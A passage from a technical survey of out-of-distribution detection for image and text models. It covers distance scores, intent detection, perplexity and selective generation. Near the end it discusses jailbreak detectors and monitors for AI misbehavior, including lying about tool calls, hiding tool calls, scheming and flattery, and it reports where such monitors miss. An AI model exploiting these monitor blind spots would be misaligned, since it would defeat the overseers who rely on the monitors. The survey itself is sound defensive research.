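|---|---|---|
| Ratio of two small language models | 91.4% | 39.9% |
| CNN, top softmax probability | 94.1% | 24.4% |
| CNN, Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 27.8% |
| RoBERTa, top softmax probability | 97.1% | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 7.3% |

Replacing the CNN with RoBERTa helped more than replacing the softmax score with the distance. On SNIPS, a smaller dataset with seven intents, the distance did worse than the softmax score with the CNN (87.1% against 93.7%) but better with RoBERTa (97.6% against 95.3%).

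After fine-tuning, RoBERTa's 150 class means were nearly at right angles and almost equal in length, and the average cosine between a request and its class mean was 0.96. Familiar requests therefore varied mainly along about 150 directions, while out-of-scope requests stood out along the remaining directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the same pattern with house numbers. A single Gaussian fitted without labels worked about as well as the class means, and RMD, which mostly cancels the remaining directions, did not improve detection on CLINC after fine-tuning.

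Some of the remaining errors came from the labels, which mark "give me the weather forecast for today" as out of scope although weather is a known intent. Others involved unsupported actions closely related to supported ones. For example, the detector accepted "read my friend's text message", although the assistant can send text messages but not read them aloud.

A new assistant may have too few examples of each intent to estimate a covariance matrix well. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* tested whether the features or the covariance estimate caused poor detection in this setting. It fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples for each of 12 intents. Estimating the covariance from those 60 examples gave an AUROC of 85.0%. Estimating it from about 30,000 examples, with the same network, gave 98.9%, so the features were good enough.

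Shrinkage recovered much of the loss without extra data, raising the AUROC from 85.1% to 94.4% in the main comparison. Ignoring correlations between features gave 93.9%, the same as the energy score. On CLINC, with five examples per intent (750 in total), shrinkage gained only half a point.

### Pulling the classes apart

*Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) adds a contrastive term to ordinary fine-tuning. The term penalizes the squared distance between texts of the same class. It also penalizes pairs of texts from different classes if their squared distance is below a margin, set to the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch. If the margin is 4, a pair from different classes with a squared distance of 3 adds a penalty of 1, and a pair with a squared distance of 5 adds none.

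With RoBERTa and the Mahalanobis distance, this lowered the average FPR95 from 7.3% to 1.7%. Scoring inputs by their top softmax probability after ordinary fine-tuning had given an average FPR95 of 35.0%. The supervised contrastive loss that had helped Sun and colleagues on images raised the average FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance to 10.5%. Zhou and colleagues argue that this loss stops pushing classes apart once they are moderately well separated.

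In these tests the unfamiliar texts came from different tasks, such as newsgroup posts given to a movie-review classifier. When Zhou and colleagues instead held out one class of a dataset and used it as the unfamiliar text, no method reached an AUROC of 80%. On newsgroup topics, the new term raised the Mahalanobis AUROC only from 77.2% to 78.5%. A question about a banking service that the banking assistant does not offer is like a held-out class, while the egg question is like text from a different task.

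### How fine-tuning hides a change of domain

Uppaal and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning is needed at all. They measured distances in RoBERTa's original features and in features fine-tuned on the ID classes. The first row below uses newsgroup posts as ID and RTE, a set of sentence pairs, as OOD. The second uses full movie reviews from IMDB against single sentences from SST-2, which are also about movies. The third splits the categories of one news collection into known and unknown. The figures are FPR95:

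| Test | Mahalanobis, original | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | KNN, original | KNN, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups vs RTE | 0.0% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| IMDB vs SST-2 | 0.4% | 61.8% | 21.0% | 74.1% |
| News, new categories | 93.9% | 46.7% | 84.5% | 46.5% |

The original features separated different sources of text almost perfectly but nearly failed on new categories from the same source. Fine-tuning reversed this.

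The angles between feature vectors explain why. In the original features, the mean vectors of the newsgroup topics were only about 1.5 degrees apart, and a post was about 4 degrees from its topic's mean. The posts formed one small cluster, so text from another source fell outside it. After ten rounds of fine-tuning, the topic means were about 92 degrees apart, and a post was about 14 degrees from its topic's mean. Each class was now small compared with the gaps between classes, but the data as a whole covered a much larger region. According to Uppaal and colleagues, unfamiliar text then lands between the class clusters it most resembles.

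They suggest stopping fine-tuning early. With newsgroups as the familiar text and RTE as the unfamiliar text, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 96.1% after one round of fine-tuning to 94.5% after ten, while classification accuracy rose from 79.1% to 85.8%. Another possibility is to keep a copy of the original encoder to filter out text from other domains, as Yang, Kar and colleagues did with images, and use the fine-tuned features to detect new classes.

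The perfect scores may be partly due to text length, because newsgroup posts are usually much longer than the sentences in the OOD sets. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026), one detection score's AUROC for spam fell from 91.9% to 53.0% when the test compared messages of similar length. Another score's AUROC hardly changed (82.8% and 84.8%), so length does not explain every success.

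Original embeddings are still used to reject questions from other domains. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) screens questions to an assistant that answers from a fixed collection of documents. It reports that on some datasets, KNN on the full embeddings is about as accurate as its own detectors, which use fewer dimensions.

### Background shift and semantic shift

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) explain such reversals by dividing a text's features into two groups. Semantic features s help predict the label, while background features b, such as style or general subject, do not. A semantic shift changes s, and a background shift changes b, as when a movie-review classifier receives restaurant reviews. For the banking assistant, a transfer request in unusually formal language is a background shift, a request for an unsupported banking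 service is mainly a semantic shift, and the egg question is both.

If b is independent of both s and the label y, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | s, b) ∝ p(y) · p(s | y) · p(b).

The background factor p(b) is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore can't reveal a background shift. A density does depend on b, because log p(s, b) = log p(s) + log p(b), but ordinary variation in the background can then hide a small change in the semantic features s.

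To measure density, Arora and colleagues used the perplexity of a language model, which is a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where T is the number of tokens. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8, as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Dividing by T keeps long texts from looking unfamiliar merely because they are long.

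They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on the ID texts and compared its perplexity with the top softmax probability of a RoBERTa classifier of similar size. The figures are AUROCs:

| Test | Shift | Perplexity | Top softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 vs Yelp business reviews | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| IMDB vs Yelp business reviews | Background | 77.9% | 67.1% |
| News, five categories vs the rest | Semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% |
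| Encyclopedia topics, four vs the rest | Semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs and worse on both semantic ones. The first row is a success for perplexity only for some uses. The classifier trained on SST-2 was 94.4% accurate on the business reviews, slightly better than on the SST-2 test sentences, so rejecting the reviews would gain nothing.

Perplexity can also be low for unfamiliar text that is easy to predict, just as image likelihoods can be high for unfamiliar simple pictures. In a test that added "and true is true" five times to each text, perplexity had an AUROC of 19.6%, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. The softmax score was close to guessing, at 51.6%.

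A likelihood ratio might correct this. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares a text's likelihood under a fine-tuned model with its likelihood under the original model. Both models should predict repetitive text well, so much of the effect of repetition should cancel. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses this ratio as its main baseline. The paper's own detector, which tracks features across layers, had trouble with CLINC because the features were too coarse to capture the differences between intents.

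### Embeddings from large language models

The encoders in these tests are small by current standards, but *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. One of its tests closely resembles the banking assistant case, treating half of CLINC's banking intents as in-distribution and the other half as out-of-distribution. The paper compared Mahalanobis distance with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the input's embedding and that of the most similar stored example.

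Without fine-tuning, both scores had AUROCs of at least 99% on texts from other sources at every model size. On the unknown banking intents, the cosine AUROC was 89.1% for the smallest model and 95.6% for the largest. The largest model still accepted 20.0% of the unknown requests at the 95% threshold.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest model to write the name of the correct intent. These are the AUROCs on the unknown banking intents:

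| Examples per intent | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 90.5% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| All | 95.8% | 96.4% |

With all the data, RoBERTa reached only 82.1% with the Mahalanobis distance and 79.3% with cosine. Training LLaMA to generate the class name also preserved detection better than adding a classification layer, so how much fine-tuning harms detection depends partly on the training task.

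Liu and colleagues conclude that cosine distance is the better detector, but the table shows a clear advantage only when examples are few. With one example per intent, each example is its own class mean, so the estimated covariance is a matrix of zeros and the Mahalanobis distance is uninformative. With five, shrinkage might have closed much of the gap, as it did for RoBERTa, but the comparison doesn't include it. On CLINC's travel intents with all the data, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better, at 98.0% against 97.8%.

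They attribute cosine distance's success to how LLaMA's vectors spread out. On CLINC, the average cosine similarity between two sentences was 0.47 for LLaMA and 0.999 for RoBERTa, whose vectors all point in nearly the same direction. This may explain why cosine distance did worse than Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa without fine-tuning, with AUROCs of 91.9% and 97.1% when SST-2 was the ID set. The explanation is less convincing for RoBERTa's errors on banking intents after fine-tuning, because Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning on CLINC makes the class means nearly perpendicular to each other.

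A large model may not be necessary for intent detection. In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) draw boundaries around several clusters of embeddings from a small sentence encoder. They report outperforming their baselines on CLINC and two other intent datasets.

### When unfamiliar texts are close together

Some recent work uses the same scores to find toxic text, treating ordinary messages as the ID data. *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 80% to 84% for KNN on text embeddings, but FPR95 was typically above 80%.

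Saghir found that distances can rank toxic text as more familiar than ordinary text. The features were nine numbers that describe how a small language model's internal representation changes from layer to layer. On hateful tweets, a Mahalanobis-type distance had an AUROC of 44.4%, which is worse than chance. A simple classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 64.4%, so the features did contain useful information.

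A group's average squared distance from the ID mean is the squared distance of the group's own center from that mean plus the group's spread around its center. Suppose the toxic messages have a squared center distance of 2 and a spread of 5, for a total of 7. If the ordinary messages have a squared center distance of 0 and a spread of 9, their total is 9, so they are farther away on average even though their center is closer. Saghir measured this pattern in the hateful tweets. Generative models similarly give a high likelihood to images that vary less than their training data.

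Correcting for spread does not always help. When Saghir artificially gave both groups the same spread, the AUROC rose to 54.5% on hateful tweets but fell from 74.2% to 63.6% on spam. The adjustment also requires knowing which messages are toxic.

Broader comparisons have not found one best score for text either. Saghir cites NLP-ADBench, a benchmark in which no method was best on all eight datasets. *Text-ADBench* (2025), which tests detectors on embeddings from large language models, found that performance was regular enough to predict on new datasets from earlier results.

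## Detecting unfamiliar prompts to language models that write answers

Suppose the banking assistant stops choosing an intent from a list and has a language model write its replies. The detector then has no class means to compare a prompt with. It can still fit one Gaussian to all the familiar prompts and measure how far a new prompt is from their mean, but somebody has to decide which prompts count as familiar.

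For a model trained on one narrow task, the training set is the natural reference set. A general-purpose model's pretraining data are enormous and usually not public, so the operator has to choose a reference set instead. A question about boiling an egg is unfamiliar compared with past customer questions, even if the model's training data contained thousands of recipes, but ordinary compared with a broad sample of chat requests. Recent reference sets range in size from 200–250 texts per task (Saghir) to about 40,000 prompts (*Trust The Typical*).

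### Distances for prompts and answers

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied narrow models, one that summarizes BBC news articles and one that translates English into French. Both have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, so a detector can check either side:

1. Average the encoder's final-layer vectors over the tokens of the input. Do the same with the decoder's vectors for the output.
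2. Fit one Gaussian to the averages for the training inputs and another to those for the training outputs.
3. Fit two background Gaussians in the same way, using a broad collection of web text as the inputs and the model's own writing about it as the outputs.
4. Score a new input or output by its squared distance to the training Gaussian minus its squared distance to the background Gaussian.

This is RMD with a background fitted to outside web text. The training data have no labels here, so the usual background would equal the training Gaussian and every score would be zero. A prompt with a squared distance of 700 to the training data and 650 to the web text scores 50, which means it looks more like general web text than like the training data.

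Using the model's own writing for the output background means nobody has to write summaries of web pages. The background then also includes the faults that appear when the model handles unfamiliar text. For example, the BBC summarizer often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

The table gives AUROCs for the summarizer, with BBC articles as the ID data. The classifier in the last row is a logistic regression trained to separate BBC articles from web text.

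| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publications | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 42.4% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 85.1% |
| Mahalanobis, input | 65.1% | 79.9% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| RMD, input | 82.8% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis, output | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| RMD, output | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Classifier, input | 99.7% | 95.9% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

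Perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles, perhaps partly because stock phrases such as copyright notices are easy to predict. The classifier had the best AUROC on those articles, but its scores for other news and chat dialogues largely overlapped. RMD scored other news between BBC articles and dialogues, which is more useful to an operator who wants to accept near-OOD inputs and reject far-OOD ones.

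For the translator, RMD on the input had an AUROC of 95.7% on passages from the Koran and 94.3% on Reddit comments, but only 38.9% on legal texts. This mistake looks reasonable, because the legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set, and the model translated them well.

In the one comparison available, replacing the translator's background corpus of web text with sentences from another web corpus gave very similar results. Both corpora are broad, so we can't tell from this whether a narrow one would work.

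### Choosing which answers to withhold

Rejecting every unfamiliar input would discard good outputs, since a model trained on BBC articles can summarize many CNN articles well. Ren, Luo and colleagues therefore tried to predict the quality of each output and withhold the worst, an approach they call selective generation.

Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four datasets. Kendall's τ measures how well a score agrees with their ratings. It is the share of pairs of summaries that the score puts in the right order minus the share that it puts in the wrong order. Perplexity had a τ of 0.256 on BBC articles but only 0.068 on chat dialogues. RMD on the output barely agreed with the ratings on BBC articles (0.053), but on the four datasets together it reached 0.385, compared with 0.300 for perplexity.

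The combined score is the sum of a summary's percentile ranks for perplexity and RMD. A summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for RMD scores 110, so the system would withhold it before one at the 50th and 30th, which scores 80. On all four datasets, the combined score had a τ of 0.415, slightly better than the 0.381 of a separate model that checks whether the article supports the summary. Ignoring ties, the combined score put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 65% for perplexity alone.

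Much of the gain probably comes from recognizing which dataset an article belongs to. Half of the rated summaries were of Reddit stories and chat dialogues, and the system withheld these first when it used the combined score. Nearly all the BBC and CNN summaries remained until the system withheld more than 30% of the total. Among BBC articles alone, adding RMD lowered τ from 0.256 to 0.250.

Combining perplexity with RMD helped the translator less, raising τ from 0.286 to 0.361 across all its test sets. This time τ was computed against an automatic measure of quality. RMD alone had a τ of only 0.195, and it selected better translations than perplexity did only when the system withheld more than about 65% of them.

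### What averaging hides

*AP-OOD* shows how averaging token vectors can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts, using an example in which each text has two tokens and each token has two features. Each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text averages to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can separate the two groups.

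The remedy is a weighted average with learned weights. For a learned vector w and token vectors z₁, …, z_S, the pooled value is

a(w) = Σₛ pₛ wᵀzₛ, with pₛ = exp(β wᵀzₛ) / Σₜ exp(β wᵀzₜ).

Tokens that point in the direction of w get more weight, and β controls how much more. For w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the two tokens of a familiar text have dot products of 2 and −2 with w, so their weights are about 0.98 and 0.02 and the pooled value is 1.93. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text have a dot product of 0 with w, so the pooled value is 0.

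The detector computes a(w) for the new text and for all the training tokens together, squares the difference, and sums the results over many vectors w. If β is zero, all tokens count equally, and the score can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance when there are as many vectors as features. Training chooses vectors that make the scores of familiar texts small. A penalty on short vectors prevents training from setting every w to zero, which would give every text a score of zero.

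These FPR95 values are for inputs to the same kind of BBC summarizer, without any OOD examples in training. Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publications | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 99.4% | 88.5% | 51.3% | 3.1% | 60.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 92.2% | 64.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 39.7% |
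| Deep SVDD | 74.2% | 36.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 27.8% |
| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

The improvement was greatest on other news, where averaging the tokens apparently loses the most information. On translation, AP-OOD reduced the FPR95 only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so it still accepted most unfamiliar sentences.

This comparison leaves out RMD, which needs a background corpus. One of the baselines, the Mahalanobis distance on the output, had an AUROC of 62.7% on CNN and Daily Mail articles in this comparison, but 94.4% in tests by Ren, Luo and colleagues, who fitted their Gaussian to summaries written by people. A different choice of training outputs could explain the gap.

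### Scoring each token

Another way to keep information about individual tokens is to score each token and then average the scores. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) does this to predict which answers are false. At each layer, it computes a Mahalanobis distance for every generated token and averages the distances over the answer. This would work in the two-token example if the Gaussian were fitted to single tokens, because the familiar tokens lie along one diagonal and the unfamiliar ones lie off it.

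A relative version uses a background Gaussian fitted to all the tokens the model generates from prompts in a background dataset.

The method uses a correctness criterion to select the tokens for its reference set, so the operator needs answers that a person or an automatic check has already judged. The distance therefore measures resemblance to answers known to be good, rather than how familiar the prompt is. Any advantage over an ordinary distance comes partly from those judgments.

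### How embeddings move from layer to layer

The embedding of an answer is unreliable for detecting unfamiliar mathematics problems, because unrelated problems, such as one about trains and one about triangles, can both have the answer "12". A detector can instead track the embedding through the network's layers. TV-Score, a 2024 method for mathematical reasoning, measures how much the embedding's distance to the familiar data fluctuates from one layer to the next. For example, distances of 4, 9 and 3 at three layers fluctuate more than distances of 4, 4.1 and 4.2.

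Saghir adapted TV-Score to score input texts instead of generated answers, and compared messages of similar length. The adapted score detected spam with an AUROC of 80.5%, but its AUROC was only 53.3% on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules, and 41.1% on toxic chat messages, which is worse than guessing. Because the setting is different, these results are weak evidence of how well TV-Score works on mathematics.

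Saghir's own nine features gave the reversed ranking of hateful tweets described in the previous section. Four measure how the representation changes direction between adjacent layers. The other five include measures of how much the representation varies across tokens and how the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts compare.

The reversal also occurred outside toxic text. With ordinary tweets as ID and ironic tweets as OOD, the distance had an AUROC of 43.5%, while a classifier trained with labels on the same features had 61.4%. For online comments, the distance scored toxic texts as more familiar than non-toxic ones slightly more often than not (AUROC 46.7%).

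Reversing the score would not work in general, because the distance worked on other tasks. It had an AUROC of 77.7% on jailbreaks and 81.8% on spam, even when the features were chosen without labels from the task being tested. In ten earlier evaluations, the distance was clearly better than guessing in five, and the other five were inconclusive. An operator who has only familiar texts can't tell in advance which way a new kind of text will be ranked.

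### Treating harmful prompts as unfamiliar

Some safety monitors assume that harmful prompts differ from ordinary ones, so that a detector can find them without having seen examples. *Trust The Typical* takes its reference set from three public collections of harmless instructions and questions. For each prompt, it computes four numbers with each of three sentence encoders:

- whether the prompt is closer to some reference prompt than that prompt's own k-th nearest neighbor is;
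- how many reference prompts it is this close to;
- what share of the reference prompts are closer to it than its k-th nearest neighbor among the prompts being tested;
- whether there are any such reference prompts.

Unlike the plain KNN distance, the neighbor distances adapt to local spacing. A Gaussian mixture or similar model, fitted to the twelve numbers for harmless prompts, then gives the final score.

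When set to catch 95% of the offensive tweets in the OffensEval dataset, the method had a reported false-alarm rate of 2.0% on harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. On another set of hateful and offensive tweets, the false-alarm rates were 3.5% and 61.7%.

But the harmful texts in each test came from the benchmark, while the harmless ones came from the collections of instructions, so a detector could do well just by telling tweets from instructions. A fairer test would compare offensive tweets with harmless tweets. Saghir did this, and the distance ranked the hateful tweets as more familiar than the harmless ones. Saghir used different features and a much smaller reference set, so that result doesn't show that this detector would fail too. The paper does report 75% fewer needless refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, which suggests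 that the detector doesn't simply flag everything from another dataset.

A second difficulty is that two of the four numbers depend on the other prompts being tested. If a batch contains many similar tweets, few reference prompts will be closer to a given tweet than the other tweets are. The same tweet could get a different score in a stream of ordinary requests, so the false-alarm rates may be different in normal use.

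*AdaptiveGuard* assumes that new jailbreaks are unfamiliar, but not that all harmful prompts are. It uses a small GPT-2 classifier to block known kinds of harmful prompt, which can include plainly worded requests, and the Mahalanobis distance to flag prompts far from both the safe and the unsafe examples. The distance is meant to catch new jailbreaks, which classifiers often miss. LlamaGuard-8B, a standard safety classifier, caught 72% of a set of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 12% to 50% of the same prompts when they were disguised with one of three kinds of jailbreak.

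AdaptiveGuard caught 95.5% of jailbreaks of kinds it had not seen, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. Its training data included other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar input, as well as ordinary use. The 96.8% figure depends on how common jailbreaks are. If half of the test prompts were jailbreaks, the detector wrongly flagged about 3.2% of the others. At the same detection and error rates, with one jailbreak per thousand prompts, only about one flagged prompt in 34 would be a jailbreak.

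After flagging a prompt, the system updates a small part of the classifier. It typically needed two updates to reach its best defense against a new kind of jailbreak, compared with four for LlamaGuard.

### Misbehavior absent from the training data

A monitor can also check the model's behavior. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) averages the activations of AI agents during normal runs and measures how far each agent's current activations lie from that average. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested detectors on models trained to behave abnormally in some situations. Some detectors separated normal from abnormal behavior very well, especially in arithmetic, but results varied greatly between models and tasks.

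The broadest test is MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution"), from *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Feng and colleagues trained their own safety classifiers on 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of failure, including lying about failed tool calls, hiding tool calls, scheming and extreme flattery. They trained new classifiers because developers have already trained existing ones on most known kinds of misbehavior, which makes it hard to find a kind that is new to them.

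They then added a detector's score to the classifier's:

S(x) = S_classifier(x) + λ · S_unfamiliar(x).

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the detection of ordinary unsafe conversations, so they did not use any of the seven failures to choose it. The unfamiliarity score was perplexity, the Mahalanobis distance or an average of the two. The threshold allowed 1% of ordinary safe conversations to be flagged.

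The table shows the share of conversations flagged with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from 2024. The last column is a control that uses harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

| Monitor | Jailbreaks | Scheming | Flattery | Hidden tool calls | Insecure code | All seven failures | Harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 46.3% | 37.1% | 49.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
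| With perplexity | 61.1% | 45.7% | 58.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 64.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% | 8.5% | 1.8% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With both | 70.0% | 51.4% | 59.9% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The averages in the table cover only the seven new failures. The published averages also include ordinary unsafe conversations like those in the training data, so they are higher, at 38.8% for the classifier and 45.7% with both detectors added. In both sets of averages, the detectors add seven or eight percentage points, and most of the misbehavior still goes undetected. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5%, they added less than two points to the published average.

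Feng and colleagues also report that a small classifier with a detector can match one 20 times larger without it. This is true of the Qwen2.5 models, where the small classifier with both detectors averaged 29.9% over the seven failures and the large classifier alone averaged 28.5%. The Gemma 2 models did not show this, since the smallest reached 27.4% with both detectors and the largest reached 32.9% without any.

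The choice of token vector mattered here too. The Mahalanobis distance raised the average from 31.3% to 38.1% when it used the classifier's vector for the last token, but only to 31.9% when it used the mean of all the token vectors. The classifier makes its prediction from the last token, so training concentrates the relevant information there.

Perplexity has a similar problem because it averages over tokens. When a model lies about a tool call, only a few tokens may be unusual. If five tokens in a 200-token conversation each have a log probability 8 nats lower than normal, the average log probability falls by only 0.2 nats. Flattery affects many more words, and perplexity detected it better.

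The distance had a different weakness. In a plot of one classifier's features, ordinary conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and flattering answers lay along the same line. Feng and colleagues suggest that the classifier had discarded distinctions that its training didn't require, which would be another case of feature collapse.

The Swahili results are the clearest evidence that unfamiliar conversations and harmful ones are not the same. The monitor that used Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations but only 38.1% of the misbehavior. A new language changed the features far more than a lie or a hidden tool call did.

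Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance's reference set reduced those false alarms to 7.6%, without lowering the average detection rate. A few examples can have such a large effect because variance depends on squared deviations, so distant examples widen the Gaussian a lot in their direction. The wider Gaussian probably also makes harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar, which the seven test sets don't measure. The monitor would have to rely on the classifier to catch those conversations.

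## How the detectors compare, and what a distance says about errors

Most of the results so far come from papers that proposed one of the detectors being compared. Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark provides a more even comparison. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the near-OOD or far-OOD sets in three of their tests. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. The networks are ResNet-18s, except for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. ASH sets the smaller activations in a late layer to zero and rescales the rest before computing the energy score.

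| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 82.5% | 90.9% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 93.9% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 74.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4% | 73.9% | 54.3% | 69.3% | 49.7% | 67.5% |
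| RMD | 89.8% | 92.2% | 82.6% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.2% | 71.1% | 90.2% |

None of these scores is best in every test. KNN leads on CIFAR-10, where ASH does poorly, but ASH leads on ImageNet-1K. RMD is within about a point of the best near-OOD result in each test, but it trails ASH by nine points on far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN in every comparison in 2018, when its designers tuned it on the test's own OOD data, but it is the weakest detector in every column here.

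The number of classes seems to matter. On near-OOD data, KNN is 2.6 points better than the top softmax probability with ten classes, 1.8 points worse with 200 and 4.9 points worse with 1,000. The images and networks also change between these tests, so the number of classes may not be the only cause. Architecture matters too. ASH does much worse on transformers than on the ResNet-50, while RMD suits transformers better.

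*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* looked for a pattern in these changes by comparing 22 scores, not including plain KNN, on networks trained on four small-image datasets. On a convolutional network, scores based on the logits did best for near-OOD data. As the OOD data became less similar to the training data, scores based on closeness to a class's typical features or distance from a decision boundary caught up. On fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the leading scores measured how poorly a low-dimensional model of the training features reproduces an input's feature vector.

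These rankings correlated with how tightly each class's features cluster around their mean and how closely the means align with the classifier's weights. The paper used such measurements, made only on the training data, to predict a shortlist of good detectors. A predictor fitted to VGG-13 networks worked well on ResNet-18s, where the best detector on its shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single detector did. But on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well as the predicted one.

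### Why KNN won in 2022 and lost in 2025

Sun and colleagues' KNN detector beat the Mahalanobis distance on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2022. Müller and Hein found the opposite in 2025. Across their 44 ImageNet models, FPR95 averaged 48.9% for KNN, 42.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for the Mahalanobis distance on L2-normalized features.

Normalization explains part of the reversal. KNN already used normalized features in 2022, while the standard Mahalanobis distance uses unnormalized ones. Müller and Hein compared the two on a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, the type of network on which KNN had done best in 2022. KNN had an FPR95 of 47.0%, and the plain Mahalanobis distance had one of 95.5%. Normalizing the features lowered the Mahalanobis FPR95 to 44.5%, slightly better than KNN's.

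The choice of models also matters. Even the plain distance beat KNN on 35 of the 44 models, many of which were large networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, whereas the 2022 results came mostly from smaller convolutional networks.

The ranking of two detectors can also reverse between networks with the same architecture. On Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50, KNN was clearly better than the plain Mahalanobis distance. On Müller and Hein's ordinary ResNet-50, the plain distance did better, with an FPR95 of 49.5% against 67.8% for KNN. The first network was 76.2% accurate on ImageNet and the second 80.9%, so their training must have differed, and their features probably did too.

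The Mahalanobis distance with normalized features beat KNN on all 44 models, which makes it the better default for ImageNet. The evidence is less clear on smaller datasets. For eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 averaged 50.9% for KNN, 52.5% for the Mahalanobis distance without normalization and 44.1% with it, but KNN and the normalized distance were practically tied on a ResNet-34.

### Faults in the tests

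Some OOD sets contain familiar objects. Before building NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues audited the sets then in use and, according to Müller and Hein, found images of ImageNet classes in most of the OOD sets that OpenOOD uses. A good detector should accept such images, but each acceptance counts as an error. If 10% of an OOD set showed known objects and the detector accepted 95% of those images, its measured FPR95 would be 9.5% even if it rejected every image that was really OOD.

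Contamination may therefore hide real improvements. On NINCO, which contains no objects from the known classes, normalization lowered the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 by 10.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 points over all five sets. Part of this gap may come from other differences between NINCO and the other sets.

Other OOD sets are too easy because their images have visible artifacts, which let a detector flag them without responding to the new objects. Zhang and colleagues excluded resized versions of LSUN and Tiny-ImageNet for this reason, but the systematic analysis still used the resized LSUN.

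Tuning can also make results look too good. Zhang and colleagues tuned on images whose classes did not appear in the tests, but for ImageNet those images came from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far-OOD tests. An operator facing an unexpected kind of input would have no images from the same source to tune on.

Averages can hide poor results on near-OOD data. For the SwinV2-B model with normalized features, the Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 26.7% in Müller and Hein's tests:

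| OOD set | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist (far) | 1.6% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 9.7% |
| Textures (far) | 28.7% |
| NINCO (near) | 31.3% |
| SSB-hard (near) | 62.0% |

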